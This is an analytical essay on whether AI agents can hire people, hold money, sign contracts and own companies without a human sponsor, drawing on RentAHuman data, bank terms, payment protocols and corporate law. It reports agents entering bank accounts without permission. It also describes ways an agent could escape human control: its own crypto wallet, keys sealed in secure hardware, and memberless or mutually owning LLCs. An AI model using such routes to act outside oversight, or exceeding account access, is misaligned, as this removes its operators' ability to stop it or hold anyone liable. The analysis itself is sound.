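Hundreds of thousands of people say on RentAHuman that they are available for hire. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports Liteplo's claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours, but calls the site probably a gimmick. The platform's own count was about 392,000 on 11 February and 539,000 within two weeks of the launch. By July it had passed 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The home page listed more than 787,000 profiles in early December, and Clubic has reported a figure above 800,000. Roughly two-thirds of these people therefore signed up in the first two weeks, when the site was in the news.

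Creating a profile takes little effort, and far fewer people prepared for paid work. ADN Radio's *¿Tu jefe es un Bot?* (2026) reports that in the first week, only 13% of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet then required for payment. A $40 job had 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found more than 160,000 people on the site and 81 agents posting jobs. Liteplo said that real companies were using the platform, and the technology site Gizmodo found that he worked at one of them, according to Teletica.

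The job count was also misleading. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page advertised 12,049 bounties. A single post could ask for up to 500 workers, and the 303 posts they found offered exactly 12,049 places in total. Clients had filled only 0.8% of these places according to one table in the paper, though other figures in the paper imply about 2.4%.

Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who tried to earn money on the platform in the second week and made nothing. One of the two researchers also earned nothing. He applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted his application. Escrow doesn't protect workers who do the task while applying, because the client owes nothing until it accepts someone. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 listed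 no worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients were taking work without paying for it, though some may just have closed jobs they no longer wanted.

All of this comes from the first month, and a new marketplace often has too few buyers. The newest figures are from October. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) quotes a count of 779 listings by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. Of these, 676 were labelled as "human", 72 (9%) as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". The 9% can't be compared with the 32.7% from February, because the earlier figure is based on the channel and the later one on a label that nobody can verify. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

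Some people do get paid. In October the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler used the site to hire someone for $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Weiler came up with the idea and provided the money. It is still unknown how many jobs end in payment, because the platform's December home page lists the number of profiles but not the number of completed jobs.

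### What the worker can find out about the client

A client in Porto offered €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Somebody did it without being told what the video was for. A worker on RentAHuman typically sees the instructions, the price, a name that the client can change, and a label for the type of client. In February that label was "human" on 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Some posts that the researchers considered abusive had the platform's "certified" badge.

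The worker can't tell whether the client is an agent or a person, but knowing it was a person would often tell them very little. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls working full-time on Mechanical Turk, where tasks ranged from surveys to government projects. She has also written that people who do such work may have worked with the US military without knowing it. Humans were certainly behind those tasks, but the workers still didn't know who the clients were or what they wanted. The worker depends on the escrow and the platform's rules to get paid, whether the client is a person or an agent.

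An anonymous human client normally knows why a job exists, even if the worker doesn't, but an agent that splits a large task into pieces may create a job that no person has considered. This may have happened to the programmer behind "Cursor Agent". If the job is dangerous or part of a fraud, the principal might truthfully say that they never ordered it. (Whether a worker who didn't know the purpose could face criminal charges is a separate legal question.) A worker who gets into trouble during the job can send a message, but a human may never read it. Clubic makes a milder point, warning that agents could reduce direct contact between workers and the real client.

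### How far software can hire alone

For hiring, the weak claim needs little qualification. People accept jobs from clients they can't identify, and they did so on Mechanical Turk long before there were AI agents.

The strong claim has more support here than it did for remote work, because RentAHuman openly admits software, which may search, post and pay without pretending to be a person. Programs can clearly send jobs, but there is little evidence that they can judge the results. The claim fails on backing, because under RentAHuman's terms, as Clubic reports them, the client is responsible for what the agent does and must pay the people it hires. JURIST also says that the agent usually works for a company or a developer who connected it. The platform therefore treats most agents on the site as delegated agents, even if workers take them for human clients.

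Terms of service might not stop an ownerless agent that had a key and its own funds. It could fill the escrow in stablecoins, and a worker who got paid would have no reason to object. But neither Mehta and Deshkumar nor Pérez Colomé found a job that definitely had no human behind it. To hire people without a sponsor, an agent would first need money that it could hold and spend on its own.

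## Holding and moving money

An agent needs money to hire people, rent servers or buy a web address. A payment has four stages. Somebody opens an account or a wallet, and somebody authorises a payment from it. The payment then settles, meaning the money reaches the seller. If something goes wrong, the payer can dispute the payment and perhaps get the money back. When Sam buys a web address by card, he uses an account he opened years ago and authorises the payment in a few seconds, and his bank and the card network settle it.

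Software can already type a card number into a form or sign a cryptocurrency transaction. Opening an account and disputing a payment are harder for it, because both depend on who the payer is.

### What a bank must know about a customer

A US bank has to collect at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number from a person who opens an account. For most Americans, the identification number is their Social Security number. The bank checks these details against documents or other records until it can reasonably believe it knows who the customer is, and compares the name with sanctions lists. For a company, it collects the registered name, address and taxpayer number. It normally also has to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under US rules, these are anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it.

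An AI agent has no legal identity to give a bank when opening an account. Its developer can give it a name and an email address, but no government has recorded it as a person or a company. It is also unclear what the bank would be identifying, because the same program can run as a thousand copies and its operator may switch it to a newer model next week. The bank's computers could easily hold a balance for an agent, but the bank would not know whom to pursue for an overdraft or report to the tax authorities.

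Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, concludes that agents cannot use traditional financial services unless a legal entity sponsors them, and calls the document requirements "insurmountable" for software. This is broadly right about opening an account. Xu also writes that agents cannot pay for services or receive compensation, but the agent at Bottleneck Labs could pay with the company's card. It didn't own the money, however, and the company could have cancelled the card at any moment.

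Identity fraud is an exception to the narrower claim. An agent that applied for an account with a stolen name and number might get through a weak online check, and the person whose name it used would not have agreed to sponsor it. This doesn't support the strong claim, because the agent would be defeating a check.

Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software cannot simply become a party to a deal in traditional finance. It first needs an account, has to pass identity and money-laundering checks, and needs a decision about who is liable. A principal can take an agent through all of these steps, but it is quicker to skip them and give the agent a password.

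### An agent with the customer's login

Suppose Sam gives an AI assistant his bank username and password so that it can log in and pay his electricity bill. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), an agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. If Sam later denies making a payment, the bank may not be able to tell from its log whether he or the assistant made it.

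The password also gives the assistant far more power than it needs to pay one bill. A customer who logs in at Citi can send international wires, take cash advances on a credit card and apply for new accounts (Citi, 2026). Citi treats an application made online as if the customer had signed it on paper.

A code sent to Sam's phone is meant to confirm that the person logging in has the phone. If Sam reads the code out to the assistant or lets it see his messages, a correct code is evidence only that he cooperated. Citi may also phone the customer or ask for a code before it carries out a transfer. These checks could stop an agent that has only the password, but not one that has Sam's help.

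Banks already have a better arrangement for human helpers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (21 May 2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate, such as a bookkeeper, who enrols separately and gets their own username and password. The customer can let the delegate only see balances, or also make certain transactions. Because the logins are separate, the bank can tell the delegate from the customer and block one without blocking the other. The customer is still responsible for everything the delegate does, including transactions the customer did not want. An agent with Sam's password can do at least as much as a delegate, but it has no separate login that could be used to limit or block it.

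Hunton reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab detects and blocks some such agents, so Hunton's description of them as indistinguishable from the customer is too strong. Some are probably detectable because they connect from a data centre or fill in forms at an unusual speed. An agent that ran on Sam's own laptop and worked at his pace would be much harder to spot.

### The banks' response

Until recently, few customers had agents that could do any of this. In the autumn of 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act on other companies' websites, and the banks reacted within weeks. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts. Three days later, Citi announced that it does not permit them to log in or make transactions. On the same day, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster,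 told Bloomberg that his firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. Hunton, which collected these statements, writes that four institutions chose a hard block, but its table shows only three, and the fourth, Wells Fargo, changed its contract with customers instead.

Schwab's figure comes to between 520 and 1,040 blocked attempts a year, at a firm with tens of millions of client accounts. Wurster said the number was not high, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The figure leaves out any agent that Schwab failed to notice, and a single agent that kept trying could account for several attempts. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, although a source familiar with the bank said the bank had not seen rogue agents in its systems.

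Customers seem to have helped most of the agents that banks found. An Axios reporter told CBS News that many had valid logins, apparently from the customers, while others seemed to have entered accounts without permission (The Blaze, 2026). IBTimes UK points out that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

The contracts don't quite match the executives' statements. Citi said in October that it does not permit agents to log in, but in the agreement it updated in November, it only cautions customers against using them. If a customer ignores the caution, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised, even when the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority. The same applies if the password leaks from the agent to somebody else. Citi's own AI tools are exempt. A Citi spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use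 by customers* said the update was meant to make the risks clearer.

JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), dated 18 March, months before Dimon spoke, entitles the bank to rely on an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and makes the customer responsible for the agent's mistakes. *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, reports that the bank revised its terms on 27 October to bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. Hunton says an updated agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both dates may refer to the same revision.

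Wells Fargo's new online access terms took effect on 24 November. Under them, the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it may block some tools (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). According to Hunton, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank accepts no duty to monitor them.

A bank can enforce a ban on agents only against those it recognises, so it still has reason to write rules about who pays for the mistakes of any agents it fails to detect.

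JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website require an agent to identify itself at all times, label its traffic and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. An agent that obeys these rules is easy to block, while a concealed agent can carry on until somebody notices. As long as the bank refuses to let any outside agent move money, a customer who wants a bill paid has little reason to use an agent that follows the rules. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, but it will have the same problem unless the companies give some of those agents access.

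### Disputing an agent's payment

A customer who gives an agent a password may lose a right to get money back. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. For example, a customer who reports a lost or stolen bank card within two business days usually loses no more than $50 if a thief uses it. But Realtid, citing the trade publication Payments Dive, explains that a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person's access had ended. No court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

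Suppose Sam tells his assistant at noon to stop making payments, and at three o'clock it sends $400 to the wrong company. Sam has told only the assistant, so under Wells Fargo's terms, as Realtid describes them, he remains responsible until he tells the bank, and he must keep proof that he withdrew his permission. JPMorgan Chase already required customers in March to keep evidence of a timely revocation and produce it on request, although the trade newspaper American Banker thought Wells Fargo was probably the first bank to tie a customer's responsibility to such proof.

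Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove that an agent carried on after they told it to stop. The terms don't settle this, because both banks' disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows. Changing the password would probably protect Sam better than arguing about it afterwards.

Some banks already offer a safer connection for agents that only need to read account data. In open banking, Sam logs in on the bank's own page and approves a request, and an intermediary such as Plaid receives permission to read certain data. The agent never sees his password, and Sam can withdraw the permission without changing his password. JPMorgan Chase and Citi allow this for balances and similar information, but not for payments. An agent with this access could warn Sam that the electricity bill will overdraw his account, but he would have to pay the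 bill himself.

Agents can also make payments through an approved connection. The investor David Sacks, quoted by The Blaze, gave American Express as an example, because Muse users can grant the assistant access to their accounts and limit or revoke that access. He considered read-only access a sensible interim step. Banks also have a commercial reason to go slowly, since an agent could move a customer's idle savings to a higher-interest account elsewhere.

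### A card purchase with signed permission

Payment companies want to let agents buy things without giving the agents passwords. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has allowed. The user's phone holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later changes an amount in the mandate from $12 to $120, the signature no longer matches the text.

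Suppose Sam is at his phone and asks an agent to find and buy a web address for his business. In the first version of AP2, a card purchase goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent searches several registrars and picks an address that costs $12 for a year.
2. The registrar draws up a cart with the address, the period and the price, and signs it. It has now committed itself to those terms.
3. Sam's phone shows him the cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control. He approves it with his fingerprint, and the phone signs it.
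4. The agent sends the registrar the signed approval. A separate wallet provider looks after Sam's card details, so the agent doesn't need the card number.
5. The registrar checks that Sam's signature is valid and that the cart is the one it offered.
6. Sam's bank receives a payment mandate, which tells it that an agent took part and whether Sam was present. If the bank approves the payment, the money moves through the ordinary card system.

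Sam could also sign an intent mandate in advance and go to bed. The mandate would allow the agent to buy one address from a list, for at most $15, before Friday. The registrar would then compare the agent's order with those limits. If they were too vague, it could ask Sam to confirm the purchase. His signature would not show that the agent chose well. If he had asked for "a good address for my business", a misspelled $14 address might still meet the terms he signed.

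The records would help in a dispute. If Sam approved $12 and the registrar charged $120, the signed cart would show the amount he approved. But if he approved the wrong address without reading it, the cart would prove he approved it, leaving him with a weaker case than he has now when he disputes a charge he doesn't recognize on his statement.

With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a substitute tied to a particular agent, which the bank can cancel without cancelling the card. Both are early forms of what the industry calls Know Your Agent.

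All three systems make delegated agents easier to use. A card payment through any of them uses a card that a bank issued to a customer whose identity it had checked. An ownerless agent would have no card and nobody to sign the mandate, so better payment protocols of this kind don't help it pay on its own.

### A stablecoin payment without an account

Cryptocurrency does not require a bank account. To create a wallet, a computer picks a random number between 1 and roughly 10^77, which serves as the private key. A formula turns the private key into a public key and then into an address, to which anyone can send money. The calculation takes a fraction of a second but is practically impossible to reverse. There are too many possible keys for anyone to guess somebody else's.

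An agent can do all this by itself in less than a second. No company has to approve the wallet, so nobody asks for a name. To spend the money, the wallet's software signs a transaction with the private key, and the computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money. They have no way to check whether a person or a program produced the signature, and no reason to. Gong expects agents to experiment first in decentralised finance, the part of the crypto economy that runs on such wallets, because software can already use it without an account designed for humans. (He adds that this does not make it safer.)

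An exchange, by contrast, normally keeps the private key to a wallet that a customer opens there, and checks the customer's identity much as a bank would. The argument for independent agents therefore depends on self-held wallets.

The payment protocol x402, which the American crypto exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, connects such wallets to ordinary web services. It is named after the web's code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Gong notes that Coinbase's documentation covers agents that pay for digital services. Suppose Sam's agent has a wallet with a few dollars in USDC, a stablecoin worth a dollar, and needs a company record that costs one cent.

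1. The agent requests the record from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the seller's wallet address, and the stablecoin and blockchain that the seller accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a permission to move $0.01 in USDC to that address. The permission expires after a short time and contains a one-time number, so the seller can't use it twice.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed permission attached.
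5. The seller, or a company that handles payments for it, checks the signature and the balance and submits the permission to the blockchain. The cent moves to the seller's wallet.
6. The server sends the record.

The whole exchange can take a few seconds. The seller learns the wallet's address and nothing about Sam. When a seller accepts x402, the agent can skip the sign-up forms that Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino complained about.

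Xu also recommends blockchains because they make tiny payments affordable. Card processors often charge $0.30 plus a percentage, so the fee on a one-cent record would be at least thirty times the price. But a buyer can avoid this by paying in advance. If Sam bought $20 of credit by card and the percentage was 3%, the fee would be $0.90, or 4.5%, and the credit would cover 2,000 records. Stablecoins have a clearer advantage when an agent buys one or two records from each of hundreds of sellers, because the agent would otherwise need an account and credit with every one of them.

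Disputes are the weak point, because no card company can reverse the payment if the server takes the cent and sends an empty file. Nobody will mind losing a cent, but a buyer would hesitate to pay a stranger $5,000 this way. Xu proposes smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that hold the money and release it when a condition is met. A smart contract can check the proof of a computation, but it can't judge whether a photo shows the right shopfront, and Xu lists verifying real-world actions among the unsolved problems.

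### Where the names come back

Somebody usually has to fund the agent's wallet. Sam would probably buy USDC at an exchange that had checked his identity and then send it to the agent. The blockchain keeps a permanent public record of the transfer. An investigator who traced the agent's payments back to the exchange could ask the exchange who sent the money.

An agent could avoid this by earning its first coins, for instance by selling records through x402. It would face the exchange's checks later if it wanted to convert its earnings into dollars in a bank account. It could pay somebody to convert them, but that person would then be its sponsor, like the helpers who received salaries for North Korea's remote workers.

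The company that issues a stablecoin also has some control over it. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address without knowing who owns the wallet, and whoever holds the private key then can't move them. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to, and subjects them to anti-money-laundering rules. An agent could use a cryptocurrency without an issuer, such as bitcoin, but its price fluctuates and fewer ordinary businesses accept it than accept dollars.

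Merchants often need a buyer's name for reasons unrelated to payment. A registrar has to collect contact details for the owner of a web address even if the buyer pays in stablecoins, and a courier needs a delivery address. The seller of a one-cent digital record needs neither, so buyers can most easily avoid giving a name when both the product and the payment are digital.

An agent could in principle rely entirely on that kind of trade, selling data or computing work for stablecoins and spending the proceeds on servers and access to an AI model. Xu calls this self-sustenance and suggests that agents rent hardware from decentralised networks, whose members lease out their computers for cryptocurrency. This is the best support for the strong claim, because software can use a wallet, and as long as suppliers also accept software as a customer, the agent doesn't need to fake an identity or bypass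 any checks.

Whether such an agent has a human behind it depends on who controls the private key. The person who administers the agent's computer can usually copy the key and take the agent's money. Xu proposes running agents inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that keep the key secret even from the computer's owner. But somebody still has to write the agent, give it a goal and start it. The agent would become ownerless only if that person later lost control of it or walked away.

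Xu argues that blockchains would free agents from human sponsors, but under Xu's proposed safety and liability rules, an agent with its own wallet would still depend on a sponsor, at least in the early years. Large payments might need approval from several independent people or trusted agents, and designated bodies could halt a dangerous agent's transactions. If an agent caused damage, the human or company that created or operated it would at first be liable. Xu wants insurance and deposits paid by the agents to gradually take over covering such damage.

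An agent cannot have a bank account of its own without a sponsor or a false identity. On a blockchain, it can create a wallet and make some digital purchases without either. The claim that blockchains remove this dependence is less convincing when the agent needs dollars or physical goods, or wants its money back.

### How much agents actually pay

There is still no reliable figure for how much agents spend on things their principals want. Anyone can count the x402 payments on a public blockchain, but many may not be sales. Developers send payments to themselves to test their software. Some users make payments in the hope that a project will later reward its early users with free tokens. Others engage in wash trading, secretly acting as both buyer and seller to make a market look busy.

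Wash trading is very cheap when payments are small. Somebody with two wallets and one dollar could send it back and forth 10,000 times. The blockchain would show 10,000 payments totaling $10,000, although nobody had bought anything and the only cost was the transaction fees. Analysts can look for money that returns to where it came from, or for long runs of identical amounts, but a careful trader can vary the routes and the amounts. Because an agent can open a wallet without giving a name, it is also hard to prove that a buyer and a seller are different people.

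Even a genuine sale might not involve an AI agent because, as on RentAHuman, an ordinary script can leave the same records as an agent. Total x402 volume is therefore at best an upper limit on what agents spend through the protocol.

Figures from conventional finance don't show how many payments agents make. Schwab counts attempts it blocked, not payments that went through. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, in which 75% of financial firms were using AI. Only a small share of the uses were fully autonomous, and the survey covered far more than payments. Card networks may eventually have better numbers, because a substitute card number that belongs to one agent identifies that agent's purchases.

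Consumer demand seems to be low so far. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in November that most people in her firm's data don't know what agents are, let alone use them, according to Realtid. The banks were writing rules for agents even though most of them had little experience with agents as customers.

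## Signing contracts and owning companies

When Sam's agent buys a web address for $12, it also accepts the registrar's terms on renewals, refunds and disputes. Sam may never read them, though he might not have read them if he had bought the address himself. Long before AI agents existed, lawmakers had to decide whether such deals bind anyone, because companies' computers were already ordering goods from each other in the 1980s.

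### Contracts that no human reviewed

In the United States, the basic rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing them. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for instance when someone clicks a button they know will place an order.

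The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers interstate and foreign commerce, which includes most online deals in New York. Under the act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Neither statute requires a human to review the deal, but there must still be a person on each side, and a company counts as a person.

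Sam is that person when his agent buys the web address. UETA's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and the wider law takes a similar approach. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that under US agency law, only a person can be a principal or an agent. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. A concealed agent's contract will usually bind its principal too, though the other side might be able to cancel if the deception concerned something important. If an ownerless agent promises a freelancer $200 and doesn't pay, a court has nobody to bind and the freelancer has nobody to sue. The agent can't sue the freelancer for bad work either.

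The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* gives other countries a more detailed set of rules to copy. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 4 December 2024. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7, the two sides can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

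JURIST asks whether a contract that an agent makes on RentAHuman belongs to the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform. Article 7 would normally point to the account holder. The drafters avoided treating the software itself as a party. UNCITRAL explains in its guide to the law that they left out the words "decision" and "autonomous" because these might imply that a system has a will of its own.

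An optional article 8 deals with mistakes. Suppose Sam's agent offers $12,000 for an address that the registrar advertises at $12. Article 8 stops the registrar from holding Sam to the offer only if Sam could not reasonably have expected it and the registrar knew, or should have known, that he didn't expect it. If the agent instead bought a misspelled address for $14, the registrar would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and Sam would probably have to pay.

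Such questions become more awkward when both sides are programs, as a Singapore case shows. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine made its software buy ether on customers' behalf at about 250 times the market price. The seller was a program run by B2C2, a trading firm. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were binding. Because the programs had only followed their instructions, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the firm's program. They found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. This method suits a fixed program better than an AI agent, which may come up with a plan that no programmer considered.

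### A company emptied of people

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Software that controlled a company could do all this through it. Without a company, software can't own anything, because the law treats the program as property. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that the law can assign abandoned property to a new owner when nobody can trace the old one. If Sam abandoned an agent with $500 in its wallet, someone else might come to own both the agent and the money. Fagan expects these rules to become harder to apply to software that copies itself and earns money.

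In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the Berkeley law professor Meir Dan-Cohen described how a company could end up with no people in it. It gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions over to computers, and then buys back its own shares until no outside shareholder is left. Companies often automate jobs and buy back shares, and Dan-Cohen thought outsiders would hardly notice the change. He wanted to show that a company is something other than the people in it.

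Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every director of a corporation to be human, so even a Delaware corporation with no shareholders would need at least one person on its board.

### An LLC with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, believes that software could fully control a limited liability company (LLC), a common legal form for small American businesses. An LLC's owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern proposed using this contract to give software control in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He defended the idea in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), which breaks it into four steps. Suppose Sam has a program that sells online storage for cryptocurrency.

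1. Sam forms an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody now disputes that he can, although lawyers once found the idea of a one-owner company strange.
2. He writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program determines. If the program accepts a supplier's price, the company has accepted it.
3. He transfers the computer and his rights in the software to the company.
4. He withdraws as a member.

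The company now has no members, but its operating agreement still gives legal effect to the program's output. In Bayern's account, the LLC, not the program, is the legal person, and the program determines what the LLC does. The program doesn't have to be intelligent; a simple one that matches storage buyers with sellers would be enough.

The fourth step is crucial because an LLC normally can't go on for long without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted, it dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But most of the act's rules are defaults that an operating agreement can replace. The act lists the exceptions, and Bayern points out that the 90-day rule isn't among them. Sam could therefore write an agreement that lets the company continue without members indefinitely. New York's law, as quoted by Bayern (2019)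 on an Oxford University law blog, sets a default of 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets.

Only one state has to accept this reading. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's internal rules come from the state where it was formed, wherever it does business. A Virginia LLC could run its storage service in Ohio, and Virginia law would still decide whether it needed a member.

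Bayern also offers fallbacks in case courts require an LLC to have members. Sam could form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each LLC would then be the other's only member, with no human member in either. Corporate law bars a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, but typical LLC statutes have no such ban.

Another method is to have members who can't act. Sam could pay 1,000 strangers a small fee to join and require 990 of them to agree before anyone can change how the company works. He could also pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. That would leave at most 980 votes for any change, so the program would stay in control unless at least 10 of the 20 broke their promise. But these members would be sponsors, so this method doesn't support the strong claim. Bayern's last resort, naming a member falsely, doesn't support it either.

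Sam could remain the only member and let the program run the company. He could then rewrite the agreement or take the money whenever he liked, so the program would be no more independent than an agent with his credit card. Arbel (2026) regards a human owner as an advantage and proposes an "A-corp" that humans own and AIs run, so that an AI's actions can always be legally traced to somebody.

### LoPucki's warning

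Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, saw Bayern's technique as a danger. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity in which an algorithm makes all the decisions and no human can still change the algorithm. LoPucki doubts that the statutes allow an LLC with no members, but accepts that two LLCs that own each other would work, and calls such a pair a dyad.

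LoPucki argues that a company makes dangerous software more dangerous by giving it an identity. Customers and suppliers would see an ordinary business. The company's human employees and contractors could open bank accounts, meet clients and appear in court. The software could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. The person who sets this up might want to finance terrorism or manipulate share prices, or might be a donor who trusts a program more than a foundation to carry out their wishes. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, because police can't arrest an algorithm and the threat of prison can't deter it.

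LoPucki argues that governments would find it hard to stop legal entities run by software. Software can control most kinds of legal entity in most countries, and an entity can move to another jurisdiction if its current one tightens the rules. States also compete to sell company registrations. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from these sales in the mid-2000s, so it has little reason to ask customers difficult questions.

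LoPucki's argument about companies is stronger than the one about software. LoPucki notes that programs had beaten the best humans at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and reports that most commentators thought equally advanced programs could run profitable businesses. The agents at Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs have far broader abilities than a chess program, but they still lost money. The argument about crime is also limited, because criminals already hide behind anonymous companies that they still control. The creator of an algorithmic entity has to give up the power to stop it or take its money, which a terrorist might accept but most fraudsters would not.

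### Scherer's objection, and the courts

The lawyer Matthew Scherer reads the same statutes and reaches the opposite conclusion. By Bayern's account, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) starts from New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons" and concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York's law also assigns the management of an LLC to its members or managers, which suggests that it must have some. On this view, the provisions about companies without members cover only short gaps, and courts would not tolerate the absurd result of a permanent company run by software.

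Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly covers LLCs with no members. Virginia lets an LLC form with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one. The uniform act allows this too, mainly for "shelf" companies, which people register in advance and leave unused until a buyer needs one. New York, by contrast, requires an LLC to have at least one member when it forms, according to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it.

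Bayern is more convincing on the wording, at least under the uniform act, where the 90-day limit looks like a default. Scherer is more convincing on what legislators meant, since they were probably thinking of a family business waiting for an heir. A court could easily decide that "such other period" means a period that ends. Bayern accepts that a shelf company is different from one that trades for years without members.

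No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software. Bayern expects any case to arrive late. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn who owns it and sue. He asks who has suffered any harm, and what a judge could sensibly do about the sale. Even if the judge found that the LLC had dissolved, it would still exist while somebody wound up its affairs, which can take years. This is a good reason to leave the sale alone but a weaker one to let the company carry on, because a court could respect past deals and still have somebody close it down.

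The nearest real case is Ooki DAO, a software business that was not set up as a company. It ran a cryptocurrency trading system, and holders of its tokens could vote on how the system worked. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued the group and delivered the papers through a help box on its website and an online forum. A federal court in California allowed this and treated the group as an association that could be sued. Ooki DAO never answered the claim, and in 2023 it lost by default, with a penalty of about $644,000. Bayern had warned that a software-run company could lose the same way for lack of a lawyer if its software couldn't hire one. But Ooki DAO had human token holders, so the case doesn't settle what happens when there are none.

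*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code. Wyoming's 2021 law allowed smart contracts to manage an LLC, but only if somebody could still modify or upgrade them.

### The people who remain

Even if Bayern is right about membership, an American company needs people in at least four roles to get a bank account and a federal taxpayer number.

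| Role | What it involves | Can a hired stranger do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Files the document that creates the company | Yes, and the organiser need not become a member |
| Registered agent | Receives lawsuits and official letters at an address in the state | Yes, and some firms do this for thousands of companies |
| Tax contact | Appears on the application for a taxpayer number as the person who controls the company | No, because the contact must really have control |
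| Account signatory | Opens the bank account and authorises payments | Yes, if employed by the company, but the bank will also ask who runs it |

Sam can be the organiser himself and pay a firm a small yearly fee to be the registered agent. The tax contact is the biggest problem for a company with nobody in charge. Since 2019, the Internal Revenue Service has required most applicants for a taxpayer number to name a human "responsible party" who controls the company's money. The company must report a change within 60 days, so if Sam withdrew, it would need a successor who could truthfully claim that control. The bank's own checks raise the same problem.

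Somebody could agree to appear on the forms while the software made every decision. That person would be a sponsor and would have to mislead the tax authority about who was in control. The company could avoid using a bank by trading only in cryptocurrency, but a program with its own wallet can do that without an LLC. The LLC would add the ability to own a house or enforce a contract in court.

### Reporting who owns a company

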